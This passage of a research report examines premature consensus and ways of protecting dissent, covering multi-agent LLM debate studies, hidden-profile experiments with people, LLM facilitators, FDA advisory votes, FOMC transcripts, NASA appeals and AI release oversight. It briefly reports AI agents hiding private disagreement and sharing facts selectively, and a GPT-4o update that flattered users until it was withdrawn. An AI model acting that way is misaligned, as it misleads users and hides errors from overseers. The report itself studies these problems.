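Anthropic concludes that performance on these tasks rises with model intelligence. But one model, Mythos 5, scoring far above the others is weak evidence for a general trend, and the test does not show which part of its training made the difference. On HiddenBench, by contrast, neither a model's size nor its accuracy when working alone reliably predicted how well its groups would do. GPT-5 variants did not do much better than the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, even though they reasoned better with full information.

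Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, suggest why better individual reasoning might not help. In their model, an agent that privately disagrees with the majority still states the majority's answer with probability *c*. When it does, it also adopts that answer privately with probability *a*. If it states its own view instead, the disagreement may lead agents to reconsider, and *γ* measures how much more often reconsidering moves them to the right answer than away from it.

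When nearly everyone starts out wrong, the few agents with the right answer gain ground only if

(1 − *c*)*γ* > *ca*, or equivalently *c* < *γ*/(*γ* + *a*).

If *γ* is 0.6 and *a* is 0.5, the group can recover as long as agents hide their disagreement less than 55% of the time. If *a* rises to 0.9, the limit falls to 40%.

Mansuri and colleagues tested nine language models, recording each agent's public answer and separately asking for its private one. Telling agents to value cohesion made them hide more disagreement, and their groups gained less from discussion. Switching off reasoning in the same model made agents less likely to privately adopt the majority's answer, and their groups gained more from discussion.

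Reasoning models also tended to share facts that supported their own answer. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, shared the decisive facts more often and gained more from discussion. So giving each agent more time to think can reduce how much the group learns from discussion.

These results have limits too. Agents could post only a recommendation and at most one private fact per round, so they could not argue at length. When the researchers made every agent state its private answer, only GPT-4o-mini's groups gained more. The mathematical model also underestimates how often groups recover, because it leaves out the effect of sharing facts. The experiments show that more reasoning can hurt a group, but they do not rule out that a model such as Mythos 5 has learned to use its peers' information better.

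### What longer debates change

When every agent sees the same question, most of the benefit of debate tends to come in the early rounds. In *From Soliloquy to Agora* (2026), agents turned descriptions of practical problems into mathematical optimisation models. One round of debate raised accuracy on one test from 54.1% to 79.3%. On a harder test, later rounds raised accuracy only from 71.0% to 74.0%, and on simpler tests they could do harm. *When Order Matters* (2026) reports that accuracy on 50 graduate-level science questions rose until about the fourth round and then levelled off. Unanimity followed the same pattern, so growing agreement can be a sign that agents are correcting their mistakes.

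Other results range from steady improvement to steady decline. Accuracy rose with every round in *WISE* (2025), which used puzzles that combine text and images. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) found that accuracy fluctuated or levelled off. In *L-MAD* (2026), Qwen3-8B agents gradually got worse at legal reasoning as the round limit rose from one to five.

*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) had three agents discuss multi-step reasoning questions for one to ten rounds before voting. Accuracy fell slightly as the number of rounds increased, apart from a sudden rise at the tenth. Adding agents helped slightly more than adding rounds, as it did in *L-MAD* and *M3MAD-Bench*. This seems to contradict HiddenBench, but the tasks differ. In a hidden profile, each extra agent holds one more fact that the group has to bring out, whereas an extra agent that sees the whole question provides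 another attempt at it.

Kaesberg and colleagues also compared groups that had to converge on one solution with groups that voted among several. The consensus groups finished after 1.42 rounds on average, compared with 3.38 for the voting groups. This gap overstates how much faster consensus is, because the voting groups had to talk for three rounds before they could vote. With Llama 3 8B agents, the consensus groups scored 2.8 points higher than the voting groups on knowledge tests but 13.2 points lower on reasoning tests.

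The evidence is clearer that longer discussion makes agents more alike. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading* (Huang, Alrassan and colleagues, 2026), agents with different specialities proposed investment portfolios, criticised one another's proposals and revised their own. In debates among four agents over five rounds, the share of money they proposed to keep in cash ranged from 10% to 50% at first and from 55% to 61% at the end. Disagreement fell most at the first revision, so even a short debate can remove much of the variety a group started with.

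Portfolios from the four-agent debates lost 0.27% on average, while those from shorter debates among three agents gained 2.46%. But these averages come from only two and three market scenarios respectively, and the number of agents changed along with the number of rounds. A better test used 35 scenarios and groups of two agents. When the agents' portfolios became too similar too quickly, the software made them revise again and change their original proposals by at most 10%. This raised the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, by a statistically significant 0.14, but the improvement almost disappeared when the researchers added a third agent. Returns are also a noisy measure of judgment, since a sensible portfolio can lose money.

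*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) measured convergence on questions with known answers. Three rounds of debate gave limited gains in accuracy but produced more unanimous wrong answers than private reflection did. Over twelve rounds, the agents' answers also became less independent. Unanimous errors are particularly hard for anyone supervising the system to notice, because there is no dissenting answer to show that something may be wrong.

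Long debates can also look worse than they are. Figures from Pitre and colleagues imply that debates ending after one round were right about 90% of the time, compared with 45% for longer debates. Debates on easy questions probably end sooner, so this difference does not show that the extra rounds caused the errors. The longer debates also produced 61% of all correct answers.

A program could save computation by ending each debate when the agents agree. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* proposes such a rule, in which a language model scores the group's agreement after every round. The rule draws on Wald's sequential test, which counts independent pieces of evidence, but agents that have read one another's answers may agree without learning anything new. The paper presents the rule as a way to limit computation and says that it does not improve answers by itself. Under this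 rule, a group that starts out unanimous and wrong, like X, Y and Z, would stop almost at once.

Agents can use extra time more easily when they don't have to agree. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 software projects. Agents running Mythos Preview found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and they kept finding new ones at a roughly constant rate. The agents reviewed one another's findings, but each new flaw added to the total whether or not the others agreed.

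### How this differs from people under a deadline

Bowman's groups talked less and chose worse when rewarded for speed. Sehgal and colleagues' agents instead kept negotiating until time ran out, unless something reminded them of the time. The AI groups in HiddenBench agreed on wrong answers even with many rounds available, so time pressure cannot be the main cause of their failures. Human groups also fail hidden profiles without a deadline, but Bowman's results suggest that removing the pressure helps them, at least when they have their fact sheets.

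A deadline cuts a discussion short and can also change how members behave before it arrives. These effects are hard to separate in people, but experiments with AI groups can separate them. Researchers can vary the number of rounds to test the effect of discussion length while keeping the instructions and rewards the same, which Bowman's experiment could not do. Sehgal and colleagues tested how agents respond to an approaching deadline, but their task had no correct answer.

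None of these experiments gave a group of agents a time limit and then checked whether its decision was right. The closest is the HiddenBench test of different round limits, but it used only one model and three tasks, too few for a sound estimate of how a deadline affects an AI group's accuracy. A better test would give groups the same facts, divided among their members, and the same maximum number of rounds, but show a countdown to only some groups. If those groups agreed sooner and left more private facts unmentioned, the deadline itself would be making their consensus premature.

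## Which ways of inviting dissent improve human decisions?

Disagreement helps most when it is sincere and exists before the meeting starts. Assigning a devil's advocate to argue against the favoured option, regardless of their own view, has improved decisions in some experiments but tends to help less than having someone who actually disagrees. There is less evidence for other techniques. Studies of language models as facilitators for human groups have produced one encouraging result and one disappointing one.

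### When members really disagree

In a 1985 experiment by Stasser and Titus, groups chose the best candidate 12% of the time when their fact sheets pointed to two different wrong candidates, and 24% of the time when all the sheets pointed to the same one. Stasser and Titus had expected groups to solve more hidden profiles if members arrived with different favourites. But the experiment was a poor test of this because, by a later calculation, the sheets produced the intended preferences in only about a quarter of the groups.

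Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, avoided this problem by asking people for their preferences before forming the groups. Students played an airline's selection committee choosing among four pilots. The best pilot had seven good points and three bad ones, and each rival had four good and six bad. Each student's sheet, however, listed only three good points and three bad ones for the best pilot, and four good and two bad for each rival. The students memorised their sheets, wrote down a choice and handed everything in. The researchers then put them in groups of three, told them that one candidate was clearly the best, and asked for a unanimous decision.

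| Preferences before discussion | Groups that chose the best pilot |
|---|---|
| All three wanted the same wrong pilot | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, and nobody wanted the best pilot | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one wanted the best pilot | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Everyone had all the facts | 19 of 19 (100%) |

When no member wanted the best pilot before discussion, a vote could not have selected him, but groups chose him after discussion about a quarter of the time. When one member wanted him, picking one member's favourite at random would have been right a third of the time, and groups that discussed the choice were right nearly twice as often. Whether the members split two against one or three ways made no difference.

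Groups that disagreed mentioned 71% of the available facts, compared with 54% for groups that agreed, and they were less inclined to keep repeating facts that everyone knew. Members of one group that agreed stated their preferences, found that they matched and stopped without mentioning any facts. Longer discussion is probably only part of the explanation, because Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which groups discussed hidden profiles more intensively but chose no better.

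The difference between 7% and 26% is only just statistically significant. The 62% may also partly reflect which students were involved. The researchers could not assign anyone to prefer the best pilot, so they used students who had picked him despite a misleading sheet, and those students may have been better judges or more persuasive.

Disagreement lengthened the average discussion from 15 minutes to 26, adding just over half an hour of the members' combined time. If choosing the best pilot is worth $1,000 more than choosing a wrong one, disagreement was worth about $190 even when nobody favoured the best pilot at the start. The extra discussion was therefore worthwhile unless each member's time was worth more than about $350 an hour. When one member favoured the best pilot at the start, that threshold rises to about $1,000 an hour.

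### Assigning someone to disagree

When an organisation appoints a committee for a single decision, it can look for people who disagree. A standing board cannot change its members for every question, so it may have to assign someone to dissent. From 1587 to 1983, the Catholic Church had an official, called the devil's advocate, argue against each proposed saint. After abolishing the role, it invited a real opponent, the journalist Christopher Hitchens, to argue against Mother Teresa.

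The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether assigned dissent has the same effect as sincere dissent, and describes two experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, people sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive. Each participant favoured a low sum, and the messages she saw from the others were scripted. In some groups, one of the others argued for a high sum because he believed in it. In other groups, he used the same words after the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. Participants who faced the sincere dissenter later listed thoughts on both sides of the question. Those who faced the devil's advocate listed more thoughts defending their own position.

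*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a real dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. The group knew that one advocate believed her argument and that another did not, but didn't know what the third believed. All the dissenters followed the same script for eight rounds, and participants then proposed as many solutions to a management problem as they could. Only the real dissenter led people to produce more and better solutions. The effect disappeared when the experimenter asked the dissenter to play devil's advocate, even if everyone knew she believed her argument.

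Nemeth suggests that playing a role takes no courage, and that people see no point in trying to persuade someone who is only playing one. The scripts strengthen these experiments by ruling out better arguments as the explanation. But they also made the advocates less useful than they might be in a meeting, where an advocate can press someone on a weak answer. The experiments measured thoughts and ideas, not whether decisions were correct, and because the number of rounds was fixed, they couldn't show how much time dissent takes.

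Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, compared real and assigned dissent among 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups the members agreed beforehand and in others they did not, and some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than the devil's advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their preferred option.

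A devil's advocate can nevertheless help a group find the right answer. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013) gave teams a murder mystery with a hidden profile, meaning that each member held a clue the others lacked. In some teams, one member was told to question assumptions, probe the others' reasoning and encourage them to think differently (Roberto, 2012). These teams made better decisions than teams that discussed the case freely. An advocate's awkward questions may bring out a missing clue without changing how anyone thinks, so this finding is consistent with Nemeth's results. Waddell and colleagues warn that the benefit may shrink when the hidden profile is stronger and the group most needs help.

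Authentic and contrived dissent may also work together. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009), groups of three made a series of decisions about dividing money between two alternatives. Groups were less inclined to keep backing a losing choice when their members had disagreed at the start and they also used a devil's advocate.

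Reviews of the older research are more favourable to devil's advocates than Nemeth is. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarise Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis as finding that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments. According to Valacich and Schwenk's *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, much of this research compared the technique with expert advice that nobody challenged. Nemeth compared it with a sincere opponent. An assigned advocate can easily be better than no challenge but worse than a sincere one. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues add that the technique gives a discussion more structure, which may account for some of the improvement.

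### Writing before talking

A group can also protect disagreement by having members write down their judgments before anyone speaks. This keeps the first speaker from influencing the rest, and if the answers are numbers, the group can average them while they are still independent.

Writing down a choice does not solve a hidden profile, however. Every student in the pilot-selection experiment did so before the discussion, and 26 of the 28 groups that began by agreeing on a wrong pilot still chose badly. Because no group skipped this step, the experiment does not show whether it helped. X, Y and Z would do better to spend the same few minutes writing down the facts they hold and then reading them out.

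A related method is to make each member responsible for a topic. Collins, in *Improving deliberation*, cites a 1995 experiment by Stasser and others in which telling a group who its experts were helped bring out information that individual members held privately. Collins describes the overall evidence for such methods as mixed.

The Delphi method, developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, collects written judgments over several rounds. Experts send anonymous estimates to a moderator, who returns a summary, usually with some of their reasons. The experts then revise their estimates, and the moderator takes the average or median of the last round. Anonymity reduces normative influence, since nobody knows whom they would be contradicting, but it doesn't reduce informational influence.

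Suppose five engineers in a Delphi round estimate that a repair will take 6, 7, 8, 9 and 20 months. The fifth knows that the only supplier of a part has closed. If the moderator reports back only the median of 8, the fifth engineer may lower her estimate, which brings the group closer to agreement even though the others haven't learned about the supplier. If the moderator also passes on her reason, the other four can raise their estimates. A Delphi round that reports only numbers can therefore produce a premature consensus, even among people who never meet.

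Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments in 1999. Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate estimates in twelve studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five comparisons and less accurate in one, again with two ties. Rowe and Wright found no consistent advantage over other structured procedures. This is fair evidence that Delphi improves numerical estimates, though these counts do not show by how much. It is weaker evidence about choices between options when each expert holds different facts. Delphi can take weeks if the moderator runs the rounds by post, or one sitting if the group works at computers.

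In a premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularised in 2007, members imagine that their plan has already failed and write down why. Criticism is part of the task, so nobody has to volunteer as the opponent. A team can run a premortem in one meeting, but the evidence that it improves decisions is weak. In a 2010 experiment, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins had students assess a plan for a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered the students' confidence in the plan more than other ways of criticising it did. Lower confidence is an improvement only if the students had been overconfident, and the experiment did not test whether they would have chosen a better plan.

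### A language model as facilitator

A language model can play devil's advocate and keep track of who has spoken. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 138 groups of three strangers, who used text chat to choose one of three candidates for a university post. The best candidate had four "exceptional" ratings and the others had three each. For each candidate, each member saw four ratings that everyone had and two that nobody else had. Members received a bonus only if all three voted for the best candidate.

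A third of the groups had no facilitator, a third had a private facilitator for each member, and a third had a single facilitator that wrote to everyone. After each new message, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored the usefulness of three possible interventions from 0 to 100: summarising the discussion, prompting a quiet member, and arguing for a rival to the emerging favourite. If the highest score was above 70, the model wrote a message of fewer than 75 words. Its only information about the candidates' ratings came from the chat.

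Groups without a facilitator reached a correct consensus 32.6% of the time, compared with 56.5% for each kind of facilitator. The gain of 24 points has a rough 95% confidence interval of 7 to 41 points. However, a group counted as correct only if it was unanimous, and the facilitators also made unanimity much more common. Córdova and colleagues report this second effect as odds ratios, which imply the following numbers of groups:

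| Final votes | No facilitator | Private facilitators | Shared facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous for the best candidate | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| Unanimous for another candidate | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Not unanimous | 23 | 9 | 8 |

When groups agreed, they were right 65% of the time without a facilitator and 69% of the time with one. Facilitators made a consensus much more likely but hardly more reliable, so the share of groups that unanimously chose the wrong candidate rose from 17% to 25%. Most of the additional agreement was still on the right candidate. If a majority vote had been enough, some of the divided groups would presumably have chosen correctly too, and the facilitators' advantage might have been smaller.

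Facilitators also had a modest effect on how much information groups shared. Groups without a facilitator brought out an average of 1.7 private signals about the best candidate, compared with 1.9 for groups with private facilitators and 2.3 for groups with a shared one. Only the increase with a shared facilitator was statistically significant. By the end of the discussion, at least two members had seen enough to identify the best candidate in 18 of the 46 groups without a facilitator, 13 of those with private facilitators and 23 of those with a shared one. Private facilitators raised the number of correct decisions without spreading the decisive facts more widely. They may have helped the one member who could already identify the best candidate persuade the others.

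The experiment cannot show how much the devil's advocate messages contributed, because the same facilitators also wrote summaries and prompted quiet members. Nearly everyone saw a summary, while 56% of people with a private facilitator and 76% of those with a shared one saw a devil's advocate message. The shared facilitator's instructions also listed the topics on which each member held private ratings, information that a real committee might not be able to provide.

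These groups also started out disagreeing, because Córdova and colleagues arranged the ratings so that each member's sheet favoured a different candidate, and one sheet favoured the best. The groups in *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) had a harder start, because all five members' sheets favoured the same wrong option. Each of the 281 groups chose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Some had no help, some saw a single message encouraging everyone to share information, and others had a facilitator, either an untrained person or OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model wrote every 90 seconds to encourage people to contribute and to keep track of the pros and cons, but it did not play devil's advocate.

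| Help | Extra facts mentioned, out of 30 | Facts mentioned favoured the best city | Group chose the best city |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 60% | 31% |
| One message | 1.3 | 48% | 21% |
| Human facilitator | 0.4 | 47% | 30% |
| LLM facilitator | 2.9 | 63% | 23% |

The LLM was the only help that clearly increased the number of facts mentioned, partly by getting silent members to contribute. It did not improve decisions. The differences in the last column could be due to chance, but a gain of more than about seven points over unaided groups is unlikely. Among groups with the LLM, the facts mentioned favoured the best city in 63%, but only 23% chose it. Members seem to have heard the facts but given more weight to those about the city they already preferred.

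The difference in starting preferences could explain why facilitation worked in one experiment and failed in the other, and would fit what Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found. But the experiments also differed in group size, model, type of intervention and definition of success. Testing the same facilitator with groups that start out agreeing and groups that start out divided would show how much initial disagreement matters.

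### What dissent costs

Disagreement usually takes time, and none of these experiments tested it under a tight deadline. The pilot committees had no time limit, although after 45 minutes the experimenter urged them to decide. If a deadline had stopped every group after 15 minutes, those that disagreed might have lost much of their advantage. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared using a devil's advocate with dialectical inquiry, in which someone presents a full counter-proposal, in 25 groups working on a complicated plan. The groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer.

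The LLM facilitators lengthened discussions little, if at all. Córdova and colleagues required at least five minutes of chat, and the median discussion lasted 7.7 minutes. Groups with and without a facilitator sent similar numbers of messages at a similar pace and reported similar workloads. Alsobay and colleagues fixed the discussion at ten minutes, so members had to divide their attention in that time between each other's messages and the facilitator's, which averaged 79 words. Participants found the LLM more distracting than the human facilitator, and some felt rushed.

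Inviting dissent may also harm goodwill, and this objection is harder to dismiss. Waddell and colleagues found more personal friction in teams with a devil's advocate, and warn that this friction could make a good decision harder to carry out. They recommend the technique only for teams that already have strong norms of critical thinking. De Dreu and Weingart's meta-analysis found that teams reporting more conflict, including conflict about the work itself, tended to perform worse and be less satisfied. These are correlations, so teams may be arguing because they are doing badly. *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes* (2018) describes four decades of inconsistent findings on disagreement about company strategy.

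An LLM might reduce this problem, because no member has to play the opponent. Córdova and colleagues found no difference in how people rated their group's mutual respect. In the experiment by Alsobay and colleagues, 77% to 80% of members would have worked with the same group again, whichever kind of help they had. But some participants disliked being singled out by the LLM in front of the others. All the participants were also strangers who met once online, and colleagues who have to work together the next day may be less forgiving.

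## How can an oversight committee protect disagreement when time is short?

An oversight committee short of time should start with rules that protect disagreement without lengthening the meeting, such as simultaneous voting. It can decide separately who speaks first, whether members vote in turn or together, how large a majority they need, whether their disagreements become public, and who may extend the timetable. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, made its advisers' votes simultaneous but kept them public.

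### Voting at the same moment

In 1999 a committee of outside experts advised the FDA on the painkiller Vioxx. The chairman called on members in turn to vote on one question, and the first, Dr Katona, admitted having hoped not to go first on such a difficult one. *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2021) quotes the exchange to show how these committees used to vote. Everyone after Katona heard at least one answer before giving their own, which can start an information cascade.

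The FDA ended this practice in August 2007. Members now usually vote at the same time by pressing electronic buttons, and explain their votes after the count. The FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) says that earlier votes might sway later voters, perhaps without their noticing, and that a passionate audience could make this worse. A remark during the vote could also change what later members thought the question meant. The guidance therefore tells chairs to hear everyone's views before the vote.

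The FDA rejected secret ballots because it wanted the public to know which expert held which opinion. Urfalino and Costa (2010), in *Public and Oral Voting in FDAs' Advisory Committees*, link this choice to the widespread idea that experts might collude with drug companies. Members can no longer copy one another's votes, but they still know that colleagues and the public will see how they voted.

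Newham and Midjord used 10,466 votes from before and after the change to estimate how much experts copied one another. In their model, each expert has a private signal that is wrong about 20% of the time, and some experts also consider earlier votes. The simultaneous votes show how often experts agree when they can't see one another's answers. The order of the sequential votes helps to show how much of the agreement in those votes came from copying.

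*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a study of 563 committee meetings, estimates that about half of the experts were open to influence, with temporary members more open than regular ones (55% against 38%). It also estimates that about 9% of sequential votes differed from what the expert would have voted alone. Even that much copying can make a committee look much more certain than it is. In one simulation, it raised the share of unanimous votes from 9% to 25%. This matters because the FDA follows 97% of unanimous recommendations but only 82% of majority ones.

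Both studies compare votes before and after 2007. Every committee switched at the same time, so there is no control group, and any other change around that time could explain part of the difference. In the 563 meetings, the share of unanimous votes fell from 45% to 26%. Adjusting for product type, committee membership and other differences reduced the estimated fall from 19 points to 12.

The discussion before the vote, which Newham and Midjord's model also leaves out, seems to have changed too. After the switch, members in the study of 563 meetings covered a wider range of topics, shared speaking time more equally and put more of their questions to one another. The researchers suggest that members who can't wait to see others' votes have more reason to ask what those others think. They attribute about half of the fall in unanimity to the broader discussions, but that share is uncertain because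 a difficult drug could produce both a broader discussion and a divided vote.

It is harder to tell whether the committees' advice improved. The researchers followed 215 drugs that the committees had recommended and the FDA had approved. A boxed warning is the most serious warning the FDA puts on a drug's label.

| Problem after approval | Sequential voting | Simultaneous voting |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal over safety or effectiveness | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
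| First boxed warning | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |
| Stronger boxed warning, for drugs that already had one | 6 of 27 (22.2%) | 14 of 77 (18.2%) |

The committees did not achieve this by rejecting more drugs, since they recommended 67% before the change and 72% after it. But problems with older drugs had more time to emerge, and after adjusting for that, only the fall in first boxed warnings was statistically significant. That fall may be misleading, because the share of drugs that had a boxed warning from the start rose from 39% to 53%, which may have left fewer risky drugs to receive their first warning later. Congress also gave the FDA new powers over drug safety in September 2007, a few weeks after the switch. The study is good evidence that simultaneous voting reduces unanimity, but weaker evidence that it prevents bad approvals. Simultaneous voting takes no more time than voting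 in turn, so a committee doesn't need strong evidence to adopt it.

The order of speaking can still matter when members vote simultaneously. RAPS (2013), a society for medical regulation professionals, describes a study by Broniatowski and Magee of divided votes on one FDA device panel. Members who spoke later were more likely to end up in the minority, even when the panel voted simultaneously. Early speakers may have won over the others before the vote. A chair can vary who starts, or speak last, without making the meeting longer.

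A committee can also choose not to vote. The Pink Sheet's *No Vote, No Mandate?* reports that Robert Califf, while FDA commissioner, proposed moving away from what he called "gladiator votes" and towards discussion. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees* argues for keeping votes as a way for experts to convey their collective advice. In a discussion, members can express doubts that a yes-or-no vote leaves out, but without a count, a chair can more easily describe a divided committee as broadly in agreement.

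### Publishing what members say

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, shows what can happen when a committee's private discussions become public. Its members thought the staff erased the tapes of their meetings, but in October 1993 the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that transcripts existed. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the transcripts five years after each meeting. Greenspan had warned Congress that members would stop raising half-formed but useful ideas if they expected the public to read them.

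Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, found that the change made members less willing to voice disagreement. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, found that members also prepared more. In policy debates during the four years after the change, the average member spoke 30% more words and cited 45% more figures than in the four years before, but made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions. Members seem to have read out longer prepared speeches and argued less.

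Some of this could have other causes. The economy changed over those eight years, and the Fed began to edit its transcripts lightly, which might have removed short interjections. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newcomers to the Fed with veterans, on the theory that newcomers have more of a reputation to build. Newcomers reduced their statements and questions more than veterans did, and became slightly more likely to agree with Greenspan. But they also brought more data to the earlier discussion of the economy, and their colleagues took up more of their topics. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the benefit of better preparation was at least as large as the harm from conformity.

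*Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with data from 1970 to 2008. Before the change, the Fed's governors disagreed with the chairman 29% of the time; afterwards, that rate fell by about ten percentage points. Yet the researchers estimate that publication made members' recommendations right more often overall, though less often in booms. Members who habitually favoured high or low rates suppressed that leaning to look competent and unbiased. So a fall in dissent doesn't necessarily mean worse decisions. However, nobody can observe which interest rate was right, so the researchers inferred it from a model of how members vote, and the estimated improvement depends on that model.

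Formal votes reveal little of the committee's disagreement. Over the same period, 22% of members' spoken recommendations differed from the final decision, but only 7% of formal votes were dissents. Calomiris (2020) argues that members settle potentially embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting. Between 1994 and 2013, the governors, who work in Washington with the chairman, cast only four of the 76 dissents, and the presidents of the regional reserve banks cast the rest.

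According to *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025), the Fed's final decision follows the chairman's preference almost one for one. A higher voting threshold would therefore probably change little there, although in theory a supermajority rule can stop one impatient member from ending a discussion early. Who makes the first proposal would matter more.

If a committee published each member's written reasons but kept the discussion private, members might still prepare well and conform less. The Fed's experience doesn't test this, because the Fed published everything.

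### Formal routes for dissent

A member who loses the argument in a meeting may still be right, and some organisations let that person appeal. NASA strengthened its appeal procedure after the space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. Foam had struck the wing during launch, and engineers asked for images of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them.

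NASA later gave its engineering and safety officials a line of authority separate from its project managers', and set out a procedure for formal dissent. Someone who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or appeal. In an appeal, both sides write down the facts, their positions and their recommendations, and take them to the next level of management. The dispute can go up to NASA's administrator.

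In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery, because parts of its fuel tank could still shed foam. The administrator, Michael Griffin, heard their objections and overruled them. His decision was better informed than the decision to launch Challenger, because the officials with the final say on that launch never learned that engineers objected. Discovery flew safely, but that doesn't show Griffin was right, since even a badly judged launch will usually succeed.

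Disagreement did delay a launch in February 2009. Engineers could not agree on whether a broken valve might endanger Discovery, and after a day-long review managers postponed the launch for further tests. Discovery flew in March. This was an ordinary review, not a formal appeal, so it is better evidence for letting reviews continue longer than for the appeal procedure.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has separate procedures for objections before and after a decision. While a document is still a draft, an employee can refuse to sign it and attach the reasons. Once the agency has taken a position, an employee can file a "differing professional opinion", which a panel of colleagues reviews.

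In July 2013 Michael Peck, a former senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, filed such an opinion. He argued that the plant should shut down until its owner showed it could withstand earthquakes on newly studied faults. The agency rejected his view in September 2014, and the plant kept running in the meantime. An appeal that takes 14 months is too slow for a decision due next week, but an objection attached to a draft can still help because the person deciding receives both together.

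Most of the evidence that these procedures change decisions comes from individual cases like these. The number of appeals is weak evidence, because employees may file few whether they are satisfied or afraid. A better test would compare similar decisions in offices with and without an appeal procedure.

### Was the deadline to blame?

The official investigation of the Columbia accident found clear evidence of schedule pressure. NASA had promised to complete a stage of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and managers received a screensaver that counted down to that date. The investigators concluded that NASA had gradually accepted more risk to stay on schedule. The link between the deadline and poor safety decisions is well documented, but nobody can show that managers would have obtained the images if the deadline had been later.

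The FDA has target dates for finishing its drug reviews. In a 2008 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs approved in the two months before their target date with drugs approved at other times. The drugs approved just before the date had more than five times the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons and more than four times the odds of a later boxed warning. The margins of error were wide, and FDA staff disputed the data. The study also does not prove that the deadlines caused the safety problems, since difficult reviews may be more likely to run up to the deadline.

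The evidence is weaker for AI models. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests of its model GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date in May. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that an analysis after the launch had found the model more persuasive than the company's standards allowed. But OpenAI's August 2024 safety report rated persuasion as a medium risk, a level at which its policy permitted release. There is good reason to believe the tests were rushed, but the claim that this led to a wrong decision is only an allegation.

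In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to assess its new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI said that automated tests had made its work more efficient, and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The tester and OpenAI could both be right, because automation can speed up known tests but may not produce new ones. The report did not identify a release that longer testing would have stopped.

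OpenAI did admit to a mistaken release that same month, but did not blame a deadline. An update to GPT-4o made the model flatter its users so much that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI said that some expert testers had told it before the launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but that it went ahead because its standard tests and a trial with users had gone well. More time might not have helped unless OpenAI had used it to investigate the testers' doubts.

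### Who can stop a release?

Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a Safety Advisory Group of company staff reviews the test results and advises whether the safeguards are good enough. The company's leaders decide, and a safety committee of the board oversees them. OpenAI said in September 2024 that this committee could delay a release until it was satisfied. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision and informed the board. Google DeepMind has a Responsibility and Safety Council led by company executives.

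These reviewers mostly work for the company that wants to release the model, which can give them an incentive to stop checking too early even if they reason well. Suppose three more days of testing would cost a company $6 million in lost sales and have a 5% chance of finding a flaw that would otherwise do $200 million of harm. The tests are worth $10 million on average, so releasing the model without them would be premature. But if the company would bear only a quarter of the harm, the tests are worth only $2.5 million to it, so it gains by releasing the model now, and the lost sales act as a convergence incentive.

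### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators have less to gain from an early release, and since October 2026 some have had much better access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and a workspace in Anthropic's offices. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require them to remove some sensitive information.

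OpenAI announced similar agreements in November 2026 with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

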